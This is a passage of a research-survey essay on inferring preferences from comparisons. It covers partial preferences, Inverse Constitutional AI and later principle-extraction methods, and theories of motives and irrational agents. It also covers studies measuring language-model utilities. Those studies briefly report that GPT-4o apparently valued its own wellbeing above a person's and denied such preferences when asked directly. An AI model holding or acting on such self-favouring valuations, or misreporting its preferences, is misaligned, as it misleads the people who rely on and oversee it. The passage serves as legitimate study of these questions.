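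In July 2019 Armstrong therefore redefined a partial preference as any reflexive and transitive relation between worlds. In the simplest case, the relation divides the worlds it compares into separate chains. He gave the worlds in each chain equally spaced utilities that average zero, so a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. Worlds that the preference does not cover get 0. For more complicated relations, he merged any worlds that form a cycle and then chose utilities that keep the gaps between neighbours as equal as possible.

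A reader pointed out that the result depends on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose one chain runs from *p* up through *q* and *r* to *s*, and another from *x* up through *y* to *z*. Then *s* has a utility of 3 and *z* has 2. Now add two copies of *x* that differ from it only in one atom's position, and suppose the person very slightly prefers *x* to the first copy and the first copy to the second. The second chain now has five worlds, with utilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. This puts *z* above *s*, although the person has said nothing new about either. McGeachie and Doyle's count of the states below each state has the same weakness, since the copies would also raise the counts for *y* and *z*.

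Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within one partial preference should have equal weight, because they belong to one mental model. The very weak preferences between copies would form a separate partial preference with a very low weight, and would leave *s* and *z* where they were. This protects the ranking only if we already know which comparisons belong together and how strong they are, which comparisons between guaranteed outcomes do not show.

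In September he revised the definition again, because handling relations of every possible shape took too complicated a procedure. A partial preference became a one-to-one map that takes each world in some set to a worse one. For "more people are better", the map removes one person. Applying it repeatedly produces chains of worlds, and the number of steps between two worlds gives their difference in utility. A reader of *Toy model piece #4*, the post with this definition, asked how it could express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches". A map takes each world to only one other, so it can't send the apple world to both the banana world and the peach world.

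Armstrong also had to combine partial preferences. His first method was to give each one a utility function and add the functions up, but the sum can contradict the original rules. For our dog owner, suppose D, F and the right coat each add 1 when they hold and subtract 1 when they don't. A2 and A3 then both have a utility of 1, so the agent appears not to care whether it is in the rain with its coat on, even though under its own rule it prefers to be out of the rain.

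He replaced the sum with a least-squares fit, which gives each comparison a target gap and chooses the utilities that minimize the squared errors. If someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *x* to *z*, each with a target of 1, the fitted gap between *x* and *z* is 4/3. Without the direct comparison it would be 2. With equal weights, this method keeps all 12 of our agent's swaps in the right direction. It also puts A3 above B2, so the agent would choose the flea-free dog over staying dry with its coat on, while an agent with ranking 1 would do the opposite.

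If no comparison connects two groups of worlds, the preferences still don't show how the groups rank against each other, and Armstrong gives every group the same average utility. Another reader objected with an example of two preferences. One is for more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and the other is for living in a country with a good safety net when in extreme poverty. The first compares only good worlds and the second only bad ones, yet both groups would have the same average utility. Armstrong answered that a third preference is needed, for having all needs met over being in extreme poverty.

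## Principles in ordinary language extracted from preference data

So far, the learner has started with a list of features, but a learner that studies comparisons of texts usually has no such list and must find the features as well as the preferences about them. Companies collect many of these comparisons to train or rank their language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and much else at once, so the data contain few swaps. The "agent" is often a crowd of people, each of whom has judged a few pairs.

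### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges texts by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. They want the constitution *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)).

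Here *p*ₒ stands for the original preferences and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the preferences that a language model gives when it judges the same pairs by *c*. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Generate: for each comparison, a language model sees both texts and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as choosing the more polite text.
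2. Cluster: a second model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and the algorithm groups principles with similar numbers.
3. Deduplicate: the algorithm keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. Test: a language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and answers that it favours the first text, favours the second or is not relevant.
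5. Filter: the algorithm drops principles that don't improve the reconstruction or that are relevant to less than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top *n*, which is five in most of the experiments.

To evaluate a constitution, Findeis and colleagues compared a model that used it with a model that simply chose the better text:

| Data | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
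|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite responses preferred | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with every preference reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval (responses to instructions) | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, with every preference reversed | 27% | 66% |
| Chatbot Arena, first user | 83% | 93% |
| Chatbot Arena, second user | 89% | 94% |
| PRISM, one group of annotators | 58% | 77% |

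The first three rows use GPT-3.5-Turbo and the others use GPT-4o, both OpenAI models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on responses, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution because its own preferences were already close to the annotators', so the 68% it scored with one doesn't show that the principles added information. When the annotators' preferences are reversed, GPT-4o loses this advantage and the constitution helps a great deal. But reversing GPT-4o's own answers gives 72%, more than the constitution's 66%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's habits may make it go against those habits in general, even in comparisons the principles don't cover.

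Only the AlpacaEval tests in the table used new comparisons. The two Chatbot Arena users had judged just 12 and 9 pairs, and the PRISM group 30, so their constitutions were tested on the same choices used to generate them.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most, because a language model can always propose a plausible reason for a choice, and these steps check that reason against other choices. When Findeis and colleagues chose principles at random instead, the score fell from 87% to 52% on the invented tastes and from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval data.

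Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found a weakness in the first step. Each principle comes from a single comparison, and the later steps can remove a principle but not reword it. One principle in their test runs favoured responses that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. In their first revision, they ask for more general principles and keep the principle closest to the centre of each group instead of a random one. In the second, they also use separate embeddings for content, style and sentiment to find comparisons in which the two responses differ in similar ways, then ask for principles that fit three such comparisons at once.

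| Data | Unrelated principles | Original method | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rewritten to follow known principles | 62.5% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with clearly different ratings | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The first row has only 50 test comparisons, so a gain of two percentage points is one comparison. The revisions helped most on UltraFeedback, where Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five. The revisions made no difference on the harmlessness data, which they did not filter this way. Even the best constitution there beat a list about things like cats and dogs by only four percentage points.

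UltraFeedback's ratings also indicate how strong a preference is, which a plain comparison does not. When Henneking and Beger gave the ratings to the model that proposes principles, the first revision's score rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

### Coverage and accuracy

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours in each comparison, and an executor combines these votes into a prediction. They tested each of six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with 30 principles in each constitution.

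A principle's coverage is the fraction of comparisons in which it favours one of the responses. Its accuracy is the fraction of those comparisons in which it favours the response that the person chose. If a principle about politeness favours a response in 40 of 100 comparisons, and the person chose that response in 30 of those 40, its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 75%.

A principle with very low coverage can look accurate by luck. With the original method, one model's principles for AlpacaEval had a median accuracy of 100% on the training data, but their median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of the 520 comparisons. Their average accuracy fell from 88% on the training data to 59% on new comparisons.

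High coverage can also be a problem, because a vague principle can apply to nearly everything. *PReMISE* (2026) audited several methods of this kind and found both low coverage and signs of vagueness. Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI applied slightly more often to prompts outside their own dataset than to prompts inside it, which suggests that they were too generic. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also derives principles from single comparisons and then selects a small core set. In the audit, its principles applied to only 3% of prompts.

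Clifford and colleagues tried to improve both coverage and accuracy with a refinement called ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons and drops those with very low coverage or near-chance accuracy. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it after seeing examples of where it succeeds and fails. Averaged over the 18 combinations, coverage on new comparisons rose from about 17% to 50%, and accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%. But when a language model applied the whole constitution, reconstruction accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

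A principle's coverage and accuracy don't determine how much it contributes, because its contribution also depends on the other principles in the list. Suppose five principles each cover every comparison and are each 70% accurate. A majority vote among them is 70% accurate if they all make the same mistakes, but 84% accurate if their mistakes are independent.

### One list, several decision rules

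A constitution doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving the same principles to five executors. One is a language model that reads the constitution and both responses. The other four use only the annotator's votes. Majority vote counts them, and priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. The last two learn a rule from the training votes, one as a single decision tree and the other as a sum of many small trees.

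| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

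With the original principles, the language model and majority vote agreed on 73% of comparisons. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on only 53% if their mistakes had been independent. So the principles constrain the predictions, but more than a quarter of the predictions still depend on who or what applies the principles.

The dog owner's constitution can list her goals without the trade-off between them, which the executor then has to supply. Suppose it tells her to stay out of the rain, keep the dog free of fleas and wear the right coat. All three principles are true of an agent with either ranking 1 or ranking 3. Applying them by priority vote, in that order, gives ranking 1. Under majority vote, a flea-free dog and the right coat together rank above staying out of the rain, as in ranking 3, and six other comparisons are ties.

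A flat list also loses preferences that depend on conditions. Under ranking 1, the principle "wear a coat" covers 16 of the 28 comparisons and is right in eight. The filter would drop it for being only 50% accurate, although the agent always prefers a coat in the rain, all else equal. The learner would need to find the conditional version, "wear a coat when it rains". ICAI+ can sometimes add such conditions by rewriting principles. One of its principles favours responses with concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

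With the refined principles, agreement between the language model and majority vote rose to 78%, and majority vote was almost as accurate as the language model. The similar accuracy is useful because anyone can check how a majority vote reached its result. A language model can fill the gaps in a vague constitution with its own preferences, which may raise its score but makes the constitution a worse account of the data.

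Decision trees can represent conditions and priorities, which the missing rule may involve, but they are inefficient at counting votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) leaves to reproduce majority vote exactly, where *d* is the number of principles and is odd. With 29 principles, that is 16,384 leaves, while a tree needs only 59 to reproduce priority vote. A small tree therefore tends to learn something like a priority order even if the agent weighs many considerations together. The sum of many small trees avoids much of this problem, but it did no better than majority vote with the refined principles. Either no rule based on the votes does better, or 520 to 800 training comparisons were too few to find one.

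### Different readers of the same principle

The annotator's votes also depend on which model is used as the annotator. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of principles to the same comparisons. With the original principles, two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favoured. ICAI+ raised this second figure only to 73%. When a single model repeated the task, its answers matched 81% of the time.

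Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between models to real differences in how they interpret the principles, but about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement appear even when the same model reads the same principle twice. The instructions required models to choose the better fit even when uncertain. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 80% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with itself, while GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time.

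The capability of the model applying the constitution also mattered in Findeis and colleagues' experiments. On the reversed AlpacaEval data, constitutions written by GPT-4o scored 66% when GPT-4o applied them and 39% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Two models from Anthropic's Claude family could use one of these constitutions well, though not as well as GPT-4o. Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating a constitution together with the model that applies it, and reporting which models discovered and applied the principles.

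### Features from the differences between texts

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features before they look at the choices. They compute an embedding of each response in a pair and subtract one embedding from the other, which gives a long list of numbers representing how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this list from 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, based on five pairs where it is strongly active. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results match the feature's activity well enough.

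They use the choices only in the next step, a logistic regression like the one used to fit the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when the difference in length is held fixed. This approach separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair have the same political outlook, no number of comparisons will show which outlook people prefer.

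PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, illustrate this. For both, researchers asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and differ much more in content. The learner can detect this without seeing any choices, so it can improve the questions before paying anyone to answer them.

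Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They scored predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs. Their features reached 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a neural network trained to predict the choices directly. By their calculation, the features capture 67% of that network's improvement over guessing. Their method also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did.

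The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets, so a principle extracted from a mixture of datasets may describe none of them well. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, whereas annotators of Anthropic's data prefer responses that refuse violent or illegal requests. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures a set of named traits, found that annotators favoured politeness in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets, but hardly at all in arena data.

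Annotators within a dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points is the least popular feature overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The principle "Use bullet points" would accurately describe the dataset's overall preference but not the preferences of those annotators.

Short lists of features can capture nearly as much as long ones. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a forerunner of Movva and colleagues' paper, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared several discovery methods on votes for jokes. A list of eight criteria scored 0.678, a list of 20 scored 0.686, and a list of 101 scored 0.691. The paper's full model, which also includes a component the criteria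 do not capture, scored 0.743.

A better way of combining the criteria may not close such a gap either. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that a large part of the variation in people's evaluations in its datasets could not be explained by any function of the criteria scores, however complicated. The unexplained part may come from missing features or inconsistent answers.

### Whether a predictive principle explains the choice

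Findeis and colleagues state that their method doesn't show causality. A principle can match people's choices without influencing them. In their tests, a principle that favours "overly lengthy" responses applied to 97% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena and matched the choice in 57% of those. Few people would say they want a response to be too long, but they may want more detail, which usually takes more words.

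Several constitutions can also fit the same choices equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two models extract principles from PRISM, and the resulting constitutions scored 65.7% and 66.0%. One emphasised understanding the user's concerns and the context of relationships, while the other included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. The scores don't justify accepting one explanation over the other.

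Movva and colleagues found a more misleading case in Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these prompts. The annotators probably disliked the digression. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A learner with no feature for relevance to the question would wrongly attribute the preference to sustainability.

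There is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. A language model judged that the stated reason matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, and at least one of four random inactive features in 33.3%. The difference is large, but the rate for inactive features shows that a match is not very demanding. Movva and colleagues also note that people find it hard to describe their own reasoning accurately.

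The best way to test whether a method finds the real reasons behind preferences is to use data where those reasons are already known. On the invented tastes, Findeis and colleagues' constitutions often closely matched the principles behind the data. Henneking and Beger had a language model rate how similar the extracted principles were to the true ones on their rewritten responses. The original method scored 5.0 out of 10 and the second revision 5.4, but the true principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves, so the scale is poor. These datasets also contain only a few simple principles, designed not to conflict, unlike most people's preferences.

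Both groups reply that a principle can be useful even if it played no part in the choices, because a model trained on the data may learn it anyway. Movva and colleagues tested this with the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena. They used the original data to train a reward model, which rates responses for use in training other models. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the choice in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, and a model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tasks. This shows that the feature affects what a model learns, but not why people voted against refusals.

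Explaining an annotator's choice also presupposes that the annotator had a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. In its experiments, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A language model asked to justify an answer that expresses no preference will still produce a principle, and checking that principle against the same comparison does little to expose the problem. *CDRRM* (2026), for example, keeps a set of criteria if a model applying them to the original pair makes the recorded choice, but a model that guessed would pass this check half the time.

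Comparing responses that differ in only one feature would give stronger evidence. If annotators prefer a response with bullet points to the same sentences in a paragraph, content can't be the reason. Some features, such as length, are harder to isolate. A shorter response usually leaves something out, so a learner would have to add the lost content to its list of features.

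## From an agent's comparisons to what it wants

A set of rules can predict every comparison an agent makes and still misdescribe what the agent wants. If F means that the agent's dog is free of fleas, the rule "F is a goal" only describes how the agent ranks states. The claim that the agent wants its dog free of fleas also explains the ranking, because it means that the absence of fleas makes the states where F holds attractive to the agent.

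### Motives outside the vocabulary

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may have ordered it for the cookie. A learner that records sandwiches but not desserts will list eggplant as a goal. The swap test doesn't reveal the mistake because it holds only the recorded features fixed. When the learner swaps eggplant for tuna, the cookie disappears too. The learner will predict Alice's orders correctly until the caterer puts the cookie in the tuna box.

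The obvious remedy is to offer Alice eggplant without a cookie, but the learner must first consider that cookies might matter. If only some of the eggplant boxes contain a cookie, her answers to what looks like the same question will vary, which gives the learner a reason to look for another feature. The data will contain no such clue if every eggplant box has a cookie.

In 2013 Franz Dietrich and Christian List published a theory of how preferences depend on such motives. States have properties, and at any time only some of these are motivationally salient, meaning that they affect the agent's preferences. The agent has a preference order for each set of properties that could be salient. Two axioms connect these orders:

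1. If two states have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If further properties become salient but neither of two states has any of them, the agent's preference between those two states doesn't change.

Suppose also that whenever two sets of properties can each be the agent's set of salient properties, the set of properties they share can be too. Dietrich and List prove that the axioms then hold exactly when a single "weighing relation" over combinations of properties generates all the agent's preference orders. The agent finds *x* at least as good as *y* when the salient properties of *x*, taken together, weigh at least as much as those of *y*.

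To see why the axioms are enough, suppose that on Monday *x* has the salient combination *S* and *y* has *T*. On Tuesday a different set of properties is salient, but *x′* has *S* and *y′* has *T*. Now suppose that only the properties salient on both days are salient. Neither *x* nor *y* has any of the properties dropped from Monday's set, so by axiom 2 the agent's preference between them stays the same. The same holds for *x′* and *y′* when Tuesday's set is reduced in the same way. By axiom 1, *x* now ties with *x′* and *y* ties with *y′*. The agent therefore ranks *x* against *y* on Monday as it ranks *x′* against *y′* on Tuesday.

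By axiom 1, an agent strictly prefers one state to another only if some salient property distinguishes them. So if the agent strictly prefers one of two states that match on every recorded feature, the observer's vocabulary lacks a motive. Identifying the motives is harder, because different sets of motives can fit the same ranking. Ranking 1 fits an agent motivated by D, F and having the right coat, but it also fits one motivated by D, F and the coat itself, if a coat adds weight to combinations without D and subtracts weight from those with D.

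These two agents' preferences differ once D stops being salient. In the rain, neither of the states we compare has D, so by axiom 2 both agents still prefer to have the coat on. For the agent motivated by the coat itself, being indoors now has the same salient properties as being in the rain, so by axiom 1 it wants its coat on indoors too. The agent motivated by having the right coat still takes it off indoors. A single comparison indoors is therefore enough to tell the agents apart, if the observer knows that D is no longer salient. Answers collected on a single occasion don't contain that information.

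### Features wanted as a means

The dog owner may prefer having flea powder in the house only because it gets rid of fleas. If the vocabulary includes fleas, the learner can vary the powder while holding the fleas fixed, and an owner who wants the powder only to get rid of fleas will be indifferent to it. If the vocabulary omits fleas, the learner will take the powder to be a strict goal. A learner that mistakes a means for an end therefore lacks a feature for the end in its vocabulary.

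Complete descriptions of the states solve this problem in principle, but they are much harder to give for money or a promotion, which serve many ends. Someone asked to compare being rich and being poor, with everything money could buy held fixed, may not be able to make sense of the question.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, the first starting state leads to the good final state with a probability of 70%, and the second with a probability of 20%. If the good final state has a utility of 1 and the bad one a utility of 0, an agent that values the starting states only as means should give them utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. They measured how far each model's utilities were from the best fit of this kind, and found that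 more capable models were closer. When they substituted implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the fit became much worse.

The models' preferences therefore seem to depend on what the starting states usually lead to. But a model that also valued hard work slightly for its own sake could still fit well. To test for this, we would have to hold fixed whether the promotion comes and vary only the work.

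### Beliefs behind the answer

Suppose two dog owners both value a flea-free dog at 4 and an itchy flea collar at −1. One believes the collar has a 90% chance of working, so its expected value for her is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The other believes it has a 10% chance, so its expected value for him is 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6. If asked whether they would rather have the dog in a collar, they would give opposite answers even though they want the same things.

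If the question also specifies whether the dog has fleas, the difference disappears. But the options being compared are often short descriptions that leave most of the world unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, use outcomes such as receiving a kayak and the United States introducing a national carbon tax. They present each option as an observation about the world and ask the model which *implied* state it would prefer, so the model has to fill in the rest from its beliefs.

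More capable models appear to value uncertain outcomes consistently, as a rational agent should. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election is close to the probability-weighted average of their utilities for each Democratic candidate winning. A model's utility for a carbon tax therefore combines its preferences over the tax's possible effects with its forecast of which effects would occur. To separate the two, a learner could also ask for the forecast, or include the tax's effects in the description.

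### Preferences or mistakes

An agent may also choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out the person's reward function, *R*. A "planner", *p*, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns *R* into behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). The learner knows only π.

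Watching a person's behaviour rules out no reward function unless we assume something about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. This is because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

We might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that this favours absurd explanations. Three of them take hardly more code than the behaviour itself:

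- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Similarly, if we take a sensible account of the person and reverse both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify each bias. In one experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want would have to include the size of such effects. This part of the argument is informal, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming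 language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

The result still applies if we ask the agent directly about states, because each question is a situation and each answer is an action. An honest agent with ranking 1 gives the same 28 answers as an agent that has the reverse ranking and always names the state it likes less.

But asking directly reduces how much the learner has to assume. To infer what a person wants from her walk in the rain, the learner needs a view of her beliefs, foresight and self-control. If she compares complete states instead, it can assume that she understood the descriptions, thought about them and answered sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. These assumptions can fail, for example if she is ashamed of the true answer or misjudges how much she would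 enjoy a state she has never experienced. The learner can check her understanding and honesty with factual questions, but it still has to assume that if she is honest about facts, she is also honest about her wants.

### How people infer each other's preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Jern and colleagues propose that people imagine how others make decisions and reason backwards from the choice. Their model assumes that the utilities of an option's attributes add up and that people choose better options more often. It uses the same exponential formula as the Bradley–Terry model, but allows any number of options. After someone makes a choice, Bayes's rule gives the probability of each possible set of utilities.

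In a simplified version, suppose a person either likes a candy (utility 2) or is neutral about it (utility 0), and that both are equally likely before we see a choice.

| Observed choice | Probability that the person likes X |
|---|---|
| X over A | 69% |
| X over A, B, C or D, each offered alone | 83% |
| X, A, B and C together over D alone | 55% |

In the last case, almost anyone would take four candies over one, so the choice is weak evidence about X.

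In their first experiment, Jern and colleagues asked participants to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. They also tested several ways of deriving a ranking from the model. Two use the full inference, ordering the choices either by the expected utility of X or by the probability that X is the person's favourite. Two others use only part of it, such as how surprising the choice is. Older theories in social psychology use separate principles instead of a model of decision-making, for example that a choice is more informative if the other options lack the chosen attribute. These principles can conflict, and the theories include no rule for which should prevail.

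The predictions of inverse decision-making agreed with participants' rankings. In a second experiment, which extended a 1974 study of pairs of choices, the predictions also matched a result that earlier accounts could not explain. In a third, participants did not expect people to maximise utility perfectly. So people seem to share roughly the model's assumptions. But the experiments only tested what observers infer about hypothetical choosers, so they don't show whether those inferences are correct.

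People often use shortcuts when comparing options. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. A model that gives each dependent the same weight would wrongly predict that people using the first shortcut prefer a patient with three dependents to a patient with one.

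Cousins and colleagues therefore learn the decision in two stages. "Editing rules" first transform each feature, for example by applying a threshold or ignoring it. A second rule then combines the edited features into a choice. They derive this structure from axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

- The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities for *x* against *y* and *y* against *z* determine the probability for *x* against *z*. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, 75% and 75% give 90%.
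- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some alternative against which the agent would choose the option with that probability.
- If we change two different features of an option, the effects of the separate changes determine their joint effect. A weaker version requires this only for features outside a chosen set of conditions, which lets the editing of one feature depend on another, as our agent's view of its coat depends on the rain.

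On kidney allocation decisions, their models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models, and they also show which rule a person applied to each feature. But an accurate description of the rule may not show what the person wants. Someone who ignores the number of dependents may be saving effort, in which case she would want a correction, or she may make the same choices because she thinks it matters only whether a patient has any dependents.

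### Utilities and exchange rates of language models

Mazeika and colleagues carried out the best-known attempt to measure what language models prefer. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and made the models answer "A" or "B" to each comparison. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

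*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this lets answers about some outcomes be more variable than answers about others.

The fitted utilities predicted new answers more accurately for larger models. Cycles among three outcomes were also rarer in larger models, with a probability below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent with scale.

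To calculate exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve to each:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

If two countries have the same *a*, we can set their utilities equal to find how many lives in country 1 the model treats as equal to one life in country 2:

*N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

In the preferences inferred for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

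These figures depend exponentially on the utility gap, so they are sensitive to small errors in it. A rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility gap of 2.3*a*, and if the true gap is a third smaller, the true rate is 4.6 to one. The model's beliefs may also affect the figures, since a description of lives saved in a country doesn't specify who these people are or how long they will live.

### Answers that change with order and wording

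When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever was labelled "A". It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as indifference when the model has to pick something. In support, they show that treating such answers as ties improves the fit of the utilities.

The car example has another explanation. Suppose the model adds 1 to the utility of whichever option is labelled "A". It will then pick "A" in both orders whenever the options' real utilities differ by less than 1, even if it slightly prefers the car. A learner can correct for this constant bias by gradually raising the sum of money and finding, for each position, the sum at which the model starts to choose the money. The model is indifferent between the car and the sum whose utility is halfway between the utilities of those two sums.

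Forcing a choice can also create apparent preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used the same countries as Mazeika and colleagues and found a hierarchy among them when the answer scale had no neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. One reason to force a choice is that an agent with a slight preference may pick a neutral answer if one is available. But a neutral answer can also mean that the agent can't compare the options. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish this from indifference. An agent that is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car, while one that can't compare them may still have no preference.

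Different wordings of a question may make different properties salient, in Dietrich and List's terms. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to the trolley dilemma, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", which invites cautious advice. The paper found that after a rewording, GPT-4o almost always favoured saving more people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that GPT-4o put patients' drinking habits ahead of their age when it could see its earlier answers, but put age strictly first when it could not. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models.

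Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording matters. The utilities they estimated stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed the labels or put the questions after long passages of unrelated code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task the model was performing. Five models made the same choices among 50 outcomes both with no task specified and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

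The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread is probably noise, because five noisy estimates of the same ratio would also differ. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when no task was specified.

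A learner could treat the task as a missing feature and record what the model prefers under a given task, such as writing for Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the model's preferences might instead stay the same while only its guess about what the user expects changes.

### Coherence under small improvements

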